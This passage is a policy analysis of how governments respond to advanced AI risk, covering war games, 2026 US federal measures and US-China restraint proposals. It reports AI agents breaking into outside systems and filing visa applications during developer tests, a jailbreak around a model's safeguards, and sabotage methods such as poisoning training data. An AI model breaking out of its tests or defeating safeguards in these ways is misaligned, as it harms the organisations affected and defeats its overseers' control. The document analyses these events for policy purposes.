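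This suggests that people with security backgrounds can take the danger seriously before a catastrophe. But "at or above" combines people who find the risk just acceptable with people who find it too high. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, supported the survey. Retired officials can also speak more freely than serving officials, and do not have to defend a budget or answer to a president who opposes a slowdown.

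Campaigners have had more direct contact with serving politicians. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes meetings held by ControlAI, a British campaign group, from September 2024. The group gave 126 of its first 140 briefings to politicians in person, and the rest to their staff. Members of the House of Commons made up 42 per cent of the sample, and most of the others sat in the House of Lords or the devolved legislatures. The group asked them to support a statement about the risk that superintelligence could cause human extinction. A signature shows that a politician will take a public position after hearing one side's case, but not what those who declined a meeting think, or what a supporter would give up to reduce the risk.

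The largest gap in the evidence is about the views of the people who would make the decisions. There appears to be no public survey of a representative sample of serving defence and intelligence officials on how likely they think general AI is, what they fear from it and whether they would support a limit on training.

### What players did in an AI race

In tabletop exercises, people play officials and make the decisions those officials would face. One of the longest-running is Intelligence Rising, in which four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and a large technology company from each country. The teams race to develop AI as transformative as farming or the steam engine. Three people who helped design the game and ran it 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024 describe the results in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher,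 Avin and colleagues, 2024).

In almost every game, the organisers asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns. No team did, although many players were already worried about AI before the game. Players in government roles usually reacted to problems that earlier products had caused. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules when the companies were close to the final system. In some games, governments acted firmly on safety early and then lost interest.

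Players sometimes paused development before reaching general AI, and those games often ended better. But in the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or develop the final system jointly, someone often cheated. In quite a few other games, the losing side attacked the leading side to stop it from finishing.

The game's design partly explains these results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues built it so that companies would outpace governments unless the governments acted early. They also had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The researchers list students, academics, insurers, think tanks and AI companies among the groups that played, but mention no government body. A player who refuses to wait risks only losing a game, so the result is weak evidence of what a minister would do with lives at stake.

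### Exercises with officials

RAND has brought more people with government experience into its exercises. Girven, who works on the project, says RAND ran them 52 times in about a year, using nine scenarios. The players act as the president's senior security advisers for two hours and receive new information halfway through.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a game with 50 players, 17 of them current or former officials and the rest analysts. The scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own and are spreading around the world.

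The players' first response depended on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to prevent an attack on Taiwan. If an AI had done it, they wanted China's help to shut down networks. They could hardly do both. Hugging Face also did not know for several days who had broken into its systems in July 2026. If the target had been a power grid during a crisis over Taiwan, that uncertainty could have been very dangerous.

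Once they knew an AI was responsible, players in every session wanted international cooperation, including with China, and a way to attack the rogue agents. Suggestions ranged from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Some players in every session also wanted a plan to keep AI research going so that the country could build AI defences. Smith and colleagues list seven main capabilities and five plans that players asked for, and none is a limit on training frontier models. The list covers only what came up in discussion, but it suggests that even a deadly AI attack might not lead officials to consider such a limit.

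*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later series of ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons. These players did consider restricting AI models, but they disagreed about whether that was better than pursuing the people who might misuse them. Most of all, they wanted better surveillance for new diseases and earlier warning of outbreaks, which would also help against a natural virus and which governments had underfunded before 2020.

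Most of these scenarios start after the harm has begun, so they can't show whether officials would act beforehand. RAND's Two Moonshots scenario comes closer to testing this. Players learn from American intelligence that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach general AI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached it already and asks the government for support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six sessions.

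Players often proposed more investment, looser energy rules and access to government data for American companies. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to accelerate American work or hinder China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. All the players had the same intelligence report, so they differed mainly over which danger was greater. Players who thought the first country to reach general AI would gain a lasting advantage also wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures.

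The exercises are a risky basis for predicting how a real administration would choose. RAND selected many players for their interest in AI policy, and the players received options presented as the work of their staff. Predd and colleagues attribute the choices to the players' beliefs, but a serving official would also have to consider the president's wishes.

The best evidence on senior officials comes from Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had funded, to carry out a wave of cyberattacks. A rival developer then published the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards.

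The officials spent much of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis or an unusually busy period for their cybersecurity agencies. They could not judge the model independently and relied on what its developer told them. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. Once the rival published its weights, officials lost the control they had over the first model.

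They asked for thresholds agreed in advance, so that they could start responding at once in a real crisis. In the pandemic exercises, governments had less excuse for uncertainty, because everyone agreed that a pandemic was an emergency. With AI, officials may recognise each attack as it happens but still be slow to decide that the attacks together require a new kind of response.

A crisis may also make officials accept risks they would normally refuse. For one US Army exercise, 14 technology companies and US Cyber Command imagined an AI-driven cyberwar in the Indo-Pacific in 2027, in which attacks adapted faster than human defenders could. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, was discussing how much human involvement to require when he told Breaking Defense and other outlets that there might then be "a different risk appetite than in normal peacetime". An official who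 has just accepted less human control to survive an attack is unlikely to ask the supplier to delay its next model.

Serving officials have taken part in other exercises. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025 that led to CIGI's report *AI National Security Scenarios*. *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to address the most challenging possibilities immediately. In May 2026 senior officials from six American agencies joined congressional staff and AI company leaders at a retreat that Sunnylands (2026) held with RAND, which included a "cyber surprise" exercise. Their attendance shows that the subject has reached senior people. To find out whether the exercises change officials' judgement, researchers would have to ask them the same questions before and after, and compare their later decisions with those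 of colleagues who did not attend.

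## What the US government did as powerful models appeared in 2026

In 2026 American officials had to react to real dangerous models, and what they did is better evidence of how officials respond than exercises are. AI companies announced models that could find and exploit software flaws, and some companies' models later broke into outside systems. The table lists the main federal steps from April to early December, except the defence department's dispute with Anthropic over the terms of military use.

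| Date | Federal step | Trigger and its class | Power used | Stage affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Talks with Anthropic about Mythos, which some agencies begin to use | Mythos's skill at finding software flaws (demonstrated) | Persuasion and purchasing | Use |
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | The hacking skills of Mythos and an OpenAI model (demonstrated) | The President's authority over agencies; voluntary for companies | Shortly before release |
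| 12 June | Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A reported way around Fable 5's safeguards (demonstrated, but Anthropic disputed the danger) | Export controls | Release and use |
| August | Confidential framework for reviewing new models | The June order (demonstrated) | Voluntary agreement | Shortly before release |
| 29 September | Accord with six companies | Break-ins by AI agents (visible) | Voluntary promises | Training and release, through the companies' own controls |
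| 29 September | Order renaming AI "super intelligence" | No particular threat | The President's authority over agencies | None |
| October | Super Intelligence Force | Break-ins and other incidents (visible) | Existing law, so far mainly as a warning | Reporting of incidents at any stage |
| 3 December | Deadlines for carrying out the accord | The same incidents (visible) | Voluntary promises | Training and release, through the companies' own controls |

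None of these steps responded to a purely speculative threat.

### From Mythos to the June order

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and offered it to selected organisations instead of the public. Officials at first responded mildly to the model's hacking ability. They discussed the model with Anthropic, and some agencies reportedly began to use it.

By May the White House had drafted an executive order on such models. Mondaq (2026) names Mythos and OpenAI's 5.5 Cyber as the models that prompted it. President Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs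 Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

Trump signed a version of the AI executive order on 2 June. It asks companies for 30 days' access to advanced models before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Pompilio (2026), in Lawfare's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the final text nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. The order could still have been scaled back, because cutting the review from 90 days to 30 changes few words but removes two thirds of the time for testing.

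### What the order set up

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires the director of the NSA to use classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which are "covered frontier models". Trump gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework with AI companies. Under the framework, a company can ask whether a model it is still developing qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government also helps choose those partners.

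The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before its public release. The developer can use the model internally for as long as it likes before the review starts. Trump also specified that this part of the order does not authorise any mandatory licence or advance approval for developing or releasing new models.

The rest of the order is mostly about defence against hackers. The Treasury is to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and helps distribute repairs. Another agency is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. The Attorney General is to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. These provisions address the threat from human attackers with better tools, and most are the sort of resilience measure that Narayanan and Kapoor favour.

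On 5 June, three days after signing the order, Trump issued a national security memorandum on adopting AI faster. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, the memorandum directs security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available" to their staff. The models they adopt must be reliable and controllable. This requirement could lead agencies to reject a model, but it does not let them stop a company from training one.

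The Congressional Research Service also points out weaknesses in the order. Major developers may decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. If agencies collect sensitive details about many companies' models, hackers will have a reason to attack the agencies. Trump provided no new money for the work, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its fiscal 2027 budget.

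### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block certain requests, including many about hacking. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and was available mostly to organisations Anthropic had vetted. Someone with a reliable way to bypass the safeguards, known as a jailbreak, could use Fable 5 to get some of the help that Anthropic meant to reserve for vetted users.

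Two days later, on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that he was concerned about ways around Fable's safeguards. According to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, a Politico report by Cai and Haslett (2026), senior officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, joined tense calls with Amodei. By Friday morning they were also discussing the response with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

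Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 that afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. The directive required Anthropic to suspend access to both models by all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access.

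Anthropic shut the models off for everyone, including Americans, and said it had to do so to comply. The National Law Review notes that it did not try to sort its customers by nationality. That would have been hard to do in an evening, because Anthropic would have needed to know the citizenship of every user, including those who reached the models through other companies' software. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

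Access returned after about 18 days, around the end of June.

### Whether the reported bypass was dangerous

The government and Anthropic disagreed about what the bypass showed. Anthropic distinguishes a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of hacking skills, from a narrow one, which works only in particular circumstances. It believed the government had learned of a narrow one, which essentially involved asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration that Anthropic reviewed revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

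If Anthropic was right, an attacker gained little from the bypass. The company also argued that no developer can currently make a model immune to every jailbreak. It had tried to ensure that attackers could easily find only narrow jailbreaks, to make universal ones very hard to find, and to monitor use so that it could stop attacks quickly. It kept Fable customers' data for 30 days for this monitoring. Anthropic wrote that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

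Officials, however, told Politico that they had come to doubt that Fable's safeguards were as secure as Anthropic had suggested. Someone who has found one way around a safeguard may soon find a broader one, and Fable was already available to the public. If the safeguards had failed, a foreign intelligence service could have done a lot with a few days' access. This risk may justify acting before the technical argument was over. It does less to justify giving no specific reasons in the letter, because Anthropic could not correct a fault that nobody had described to it in detail.

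Neither side was neutral. Anthropic was losing sales, and the officials had not published their evidence when the company replied. Amazon's role gives the warning some extra weight because Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and stood to lose from trouble there. A person familiar with the discussions told Politico that Jassy was responding to the administration's request for feedback. If so, officials were looking for problems in the new model, though they relied on a company to find this one.

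Officials reversed Fable's release three days after launch, even though they had been able to examine the model beforehand. According to Anthropic, the US government and the UK AI Security Institute were among those who spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat its safeguards before the launch. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak.

The directive targeted foreigners because it relied on export controls, which apply to foreigners and which the government could use within a day. Nationality was a poor guide to who might misuse Fable, since a flaw in a safeguard is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. The directive contradicted the order of 2 June less directly than it seems to. Trump had ruled out using one section of that order to create a licensing system, but he had left older powers such as export controls untouched. Companies could still release models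 without permission, but they now knew that the government might make them withdraw one.

Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. In July, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the directive fits with the June order's voluntary approach, and how it might affect companies' willingness to comply in future.

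### When the danger came from the developers' own tests

The July break-in at Hugging Face did not fit the June order's assumptions because it involved an unreleased model and no human attacker. A government review shortly before release would have come too late, unless OpenAI had chosen to involve the government during development. Several companies then disclosed other break-ins.

Between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete applications for temporary visas through the State Department's website during testing, MeriTalk (2026) reported, citing the New York Times. The applications did little harm by themselves, but they showed that a developer's test could reach a government service used by the public. For part of that time, officials were still designing a system to review models before release.

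Officials first responded to the summer's incidents largely in private. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that the administration and AI companies were discussing secret safety measures. Members of Congress attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

The framework that Trump ordered in June was also confidential. On 9 September, 28 organisations asked him to publish it. Their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), came from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), and the other signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Center for American Progress. They accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but argued that the government would gain early access to the most powerful models, and with it the power to restrict what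 the public could use, under rules the public could not read.

The organisations also worried that a framework shared only with the largest companies would put smaller developers at a disadvantage. They presented openness as a way to keep America's lead over China, and did not ask the government to slow development. Their complaint also matters to people who want a slowdown, because outsiders cannot tell whether a secret review ever delays a release or just gives agencies an early look at the product.

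### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised four layers of control.

| Layer | What the company promised |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment |
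| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently |
| Board committee | Receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them |

The monitoring covers hacking and biological and chemical threats. The companies also promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). In June officials had mainly wanted to see a model before outsiders received it. After a summer in which models caused trouble during their developers' own tests, the government's attention moved to an earlier stage, and the companies agreed to monitor models during training.

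The accord's design resembles how public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. But US law requires financial audits, and accountants have agreed on much of what an auditor should look for. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards. Until those standards exist, two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about similar models without either breaking a rule.

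An auditor under the accord also checks whether a company's controls work as the company intends. A company could pass the audit while training a much more dangerous model if it monitored the model well. The signatories set no level of capability at which training must stop, but they agreed that it might later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The White House argued that current systems do far more than people had in mind when they first used the older term. Researchers use "super intelligence" to mean systems far more capable than any yet built, but Trump's usage also covers today's AI, so officials who hear about the risks of super intelligence may have to ask which meaning the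 speaker intends.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. This put the government's work on AI under the official who oversees the American intelligence agencies. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force answers to Trump and Wiles. Trump said its purpose includes ensuring "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence".

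Clayton has three deputies. Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the defence department, is to develop a way for companies to warn the government of break-ins, jailbreaks and similar problems. Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office and a former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, leads a committee on critical infrastructure. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), leads one on law enforcement. Vice President JD Vance and Defence Secretary Hegseth are also members, according to the Hindustan Times.

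The visa applications led to what the task force called its first "action", Gold (2026) reported on 13 October in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Clayton said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations affected, repair their systems and stop it happening again. The task force's leaders also warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or failures to correct problems, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

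The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. Stan counts the task force's 120 days from that date, so they would end on 12 February 2027. The members commissioned a study of AI risks, which Sacks will lead, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. It will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability", which could include models that escape their developers' control. Sacks was one of the people whose calls reportedly persuaded Trump to postpone the May order, so he is unlikely to favour strict regulation.

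The members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, Bloomberg reported, citing the White House. They may recommend some later. Under the charter reported by the Hindustan Times, the task force is supposed to consider whether companies should be legally required to report break-ins and attempts to bypass safeguards. Its final report is also supposed to cover standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible consequences of overregulation.

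### "Brakes" and a "cop on the beat"

Clayton's public language was tougher than the President's. Trump had refused to put on "brakes". In December the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) reported that he still held that nobody could slow AI's development and did not share the fear that AI would escape control. On 17 October Clayton said that Americans wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat". He also said that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website.

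The two positions are compatible, because Clayton was talking about harm and Trump about speed. A government can punish people who use AI harmfully without limiting how powerful the next model is. In the same interview, Clayton said he wanted the government to know about each step in AI development without "holding people back". Under the distinction between visible and speculative threats, he was offering to deal with visible ones. He did not propose to stop a company from training a model because of what that model might do.

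Even the policing may be harder than Clayton suggested. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* reports that the task force plans to use existing criminal and civil law, enforced by the Justice Department, the FTC and perhaps the Securities and Exchange Commission. Legal experts doubt these laws fit, because legislators wrote the rules on hacking and product liability before AI models could act by themselves. The main federal hacking statute, for example, generally punishes people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without permission. If an AI agent breaks into a system during a test, prosecutors may struggle to show that anyone at the company intended it.

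The government has a better chance against a company that breaks a promise. The FTC has long treated it as deception when a company breaks a public commitment, such as its own privacy policy. It might do the same if a signatory of the accord claimed to have an outside auditor and did not. The accord would then have some legal force, but only over what the companies had chosen to promise.

### Deadlines for the companies

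On 3 December members of the task force met representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which the White House listed in place of xAI. They set dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor |
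| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will put internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone will be able to ask in January which companies have named an auditor. But companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards, so the auditors may start without knowing what to measure. The agreed schedule includes no pause in training while the companies finish this work.

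At the meeting, officials and companies also repeated the government's judgement that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Such discoveries matter because they might weaken the encryption that protects bank payments and military messages. Officials assessed the discoveries before anyone had reported harm from them and decided against an emergency response. The public has not seen the evidence needed to tell whether they were right.

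### The case for voluntary commitments

The administration defends voluntary commitments by pointing to the burdens of regulation. In his order of 2 June, Trump wrote that the United States leads in AI partly because it refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), adds that differing state laws would give companies an inconsistent and costly set of rules. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the administration presented the accord, Vance praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

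Clayton makes a more practical argument that officials and companies should talk candidly about new capabilities as they appear. He expects the rules to develop from these discussions, as methods of managing risk have in finance. Companies may well disclose more to officials who work with them than to officials who might prosecute them. Voluntary agreements can also be reached quickly. The companies signed the accord 70 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, much faster than Congress acted after the Exxon Valdez spill.

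Critics doubt that the promises will last. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the task force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. Representative Josh Gottheimer, also a Democrat, asked whether it would produce real protections or serve as public relations. A company can leave a voluntary agreement when complying becomes expensive. Companies that never signed have promised nothing, and officials will find their conduct hardest to see.

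The June directive is the best available test of persuasion, and it counts against relying on persuasion alone. Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The company disagreed about the danger and had not withdrawn the model by Friday afternoon, so the government turned to compulsion. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, persuasion failed because the officials' evidence was poor. But even when a model should be withdrawn, the company will probably think the evidence is poor.

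The directive also shows the danger of compulsion without proper rules. Officials acted fast, but they gave Anthropic no specific written reasons and cut off customers who posed no threat. A statute could have required them to state their evidence and let the company answer, while still allowing a short suspension in an emergency. Anthropic's proposal comes close to this. In choosing between voluntary promises and heavy regulation, the administration leaves out at least one option that a leading developer had publicly accepted.

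### What moved officials to act

The US government acted twice in June without waiting for visible harm, which contradicts the strongest version of the claim that governments respond only to such harm. Trump signed his order 56 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, because of what such models could do rather than because of a disaster. The Commerce Department acted on Fable one day after Jassy's warning, when nobody had reported a harmful use of the bypass. Anthropic's agents had already begun submitting visa applications by then, but those became a public issue only in October.

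By early December, visible incidents had led to the accord, a task force and some stern warnings, but no binding federal rule for AI developers. The government took its most forceful measure of the year in response to a disputed demonstration, while actual break-ins led to voluntary promises. If officials mainly needed to see harm before acting, the break-ins would have been expected to draw the stronger response.

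Part of the explanation may be that officials used the powers they already had. Export controls let them act against Fable within hours, but they had no comparable power over a company whose model had misbehaved by accident during a test. This fits Kingdon's point that a solution has to exist before the problem gets attention.

Whether a human enemy was involved may matter as much. Officials could imagine foreign hackers using Fable, and foreign hackers were a familiar threat. No hostile person controlled the agents that entered Hugging Face, and the administration wanted the American company responsible to succeed. The harm was also small enough for an ordinary security team to contain. One year under one president is too little evidence to separate these explanations, and each probably played some part.

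The incidents may still lead to a binding rule. The task force has until February to recommend a duty to report incidents, and the new Congress has yet to meet. Birkland found that disasters tend to change the law where an organised group already has a proposal, and several groups now have one. But a reporting duty is much milder than requiring a licence to train a model, and the government would mostly learn of failures after they had happened.

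### Whether any measure delayed training

No federal measure published in 2026 halted or delayed a training run. Trump's June order applies to models near release and expressly does not create a licensing system for developing them. The framework that followed is voluntary. In the accord, the companies promised to monitor training but made no promise to stop it. The Super Intelligence Force has so far told companies to report and repair harm.

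The June directive came closest to slowing development. It covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it could have slowed research on the company's next model if those employees had been using Fable or Mythos for that work. Any such delay would have been a side effect, limited to about 18 days and to the work of part of the staff. Anthropic kept its older models, and the directive did not stop the company from starting or continuing a training run.

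Officials may have done more in private. The framework is confidential, and Tucker's report shows that they were discussing secret measures in August. Someone at the White House may have asked a company to wait, and the company may have agreed. Outsiders could not easily distinguish that from a pause the company chose for its own reasons.

The publicly known training delays came from the companies. In November, Anthropic decided to delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, more than twice as long as the government's suspension of Fable.

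## Whether rival states could slow down together

If an American company delays training, by choice or because its government requires it, Chinese developers may use the time to catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would draw level about six months into an American pause. If China paused too, the closest developer in any other country would probably need a couple of years. A longer slowdown therefore requires rival states to restrain each other, by threats or by agreement.

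### How each side describes the danger

In their annual threat assessment of March 2025, American intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. They also thought Chinese forces probably planned to use language models for deception and for attacks on networks. The danger they described was a rival state with better AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent took the same view on 20 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

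Chinese officials talk more openly about losing control of AI. In September 2024 a national standards committee published a safety framework that lists uncontrollable AI among future risks. It describes systems that might acquire outside resources, copy themselves and try to take power from humans. Some of China's best-known computer scientists had joined Western colleagues in Beijing that March in signing a statement that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. President Xi told Trump on 19 November 2026 that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

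Such statements are easy to make, and they don't show that Chinese leaders would give up a more capable model because they feared it. China also describes American policy as a threat to its development. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it objected to countries using technological monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt the supply chain. On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi and Trump met, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips that Chinese companies can rent in data centres outside China. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company involved has its headquarters in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

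Chip controls are the strongest measure the United States or China openly uses to slow the other's AI training, and the United States imposes them without accepting any limit on its own. A Chinese official could easily see an American proposal to limit training as another way to keep China behind. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, tried to calm this fear in early December by saying that Washington was not "pursuing the strangulation of China", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He also said it insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region.

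### Restraint by threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could restrain each other without trust, an idea they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

Hendrycks and colleagues start with a state that tries to build superintelligence alone. If it succeeds and keeps control, it could dominate its rivals, and if it loses control, they are in danger anyway. The rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it finishes, and data centres are fairly easy to disrupt. A state that expects this should not make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading powers are already in this position, whether or not those powers recognise it.

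A rival would begin with espionage to find out what to target. It could then turn to covert sabotage, such as getting an insider to tamper with the training data or having hackers spoil a training run so that the model performs poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. If covert methods failed, the rival could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply. It might then consider bombing the data centre, although Hendrycks and colleagues doubt this would be necessary. In the worst case, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

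MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. But MAIM is a threat to interrupt work that goes on mostly out of sight, whereas a nuclear threat is to punish an attack that everyone would see. The damage is also much smaller, because a state would lose a training run rather than its cities. That makes the threat easier to believe but also easier to defy.

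The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that rivals could not observe progress well enough for this to work. They might count chips and miss a better algorithm, or watch one laboratory while another made the breakthrough. False alarms would be a problem too. Suppose Chinese analysts watch 20 large American training projects, only one of which is a real bid for superintelligence. They have an 80 per cent chance of recognising that one, and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others. On average they would raise 0.8 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about 70 per cent of their alarms would be false.

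Hendrycks and colleagues reply that frontier projects are hard to hide because they need enormous data centres and many employees, and that the companies' weak security lets spies learn a lot. This is plausible, but it means that better security would make rivals less certain about what the companies were doing.

It is also unclear what would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI systems that do AI research on their own and quickly produce much better successors. David Abecassis, who later worked on the draft treaty with Scher, objected that this trigger comes too late, because a rival may have very little time to respond once the process has started. He wanted clearer limits at an earlier stage. The employees who signed July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter think leading companies may already be close to automating AI research, so a state that adopted this trigger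 might soon have to decide whether someone had set it off.

Hendrycks has answered that the nuclear powers also had vague red lines, and that a vague line can make a cautious state stop well short of it. But those powers misread each other over Berlin and Cuba, and an ambitious state may treat a vague line as permission to go further.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, warned in 2025 that sabotage could escalate. The government of a nuclear-armed country might feel obliged to retaliate for an attack on a data centre on its territory. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the order of steps in advance, so that each side recognises a limited attack as limited, developing better cyberattacks as an alternative to missiles, and building data centres far from cities. These precautions would reduce deaths, but the attacked state could still retaliate.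 A limited attack may also achieve little, because developers save copies of a model during training and can usually resume from the last good one.

The 2026 break-ins add a difficulty that depends little on either state's strategy. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if AI agents accidentally got into sensitive American or Chinese systems, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that it was not attacking. If both governments expected sabotage, such an accident would look like the start of it.

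Even if MAIM worked, it would slow only part of AI development. It is meant to deter one state's sudden bid for dominance during training. Two states that improved their models at a similar pace might never alarm each other enough to act, and could reach general AI at about the same time.

### A treaty that bans large training runs

Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025 to prevent superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely, which could take decades. They define general AI as systems that perform at human level across all cognitive domains, and want to stop development before such systems can automate AI research.

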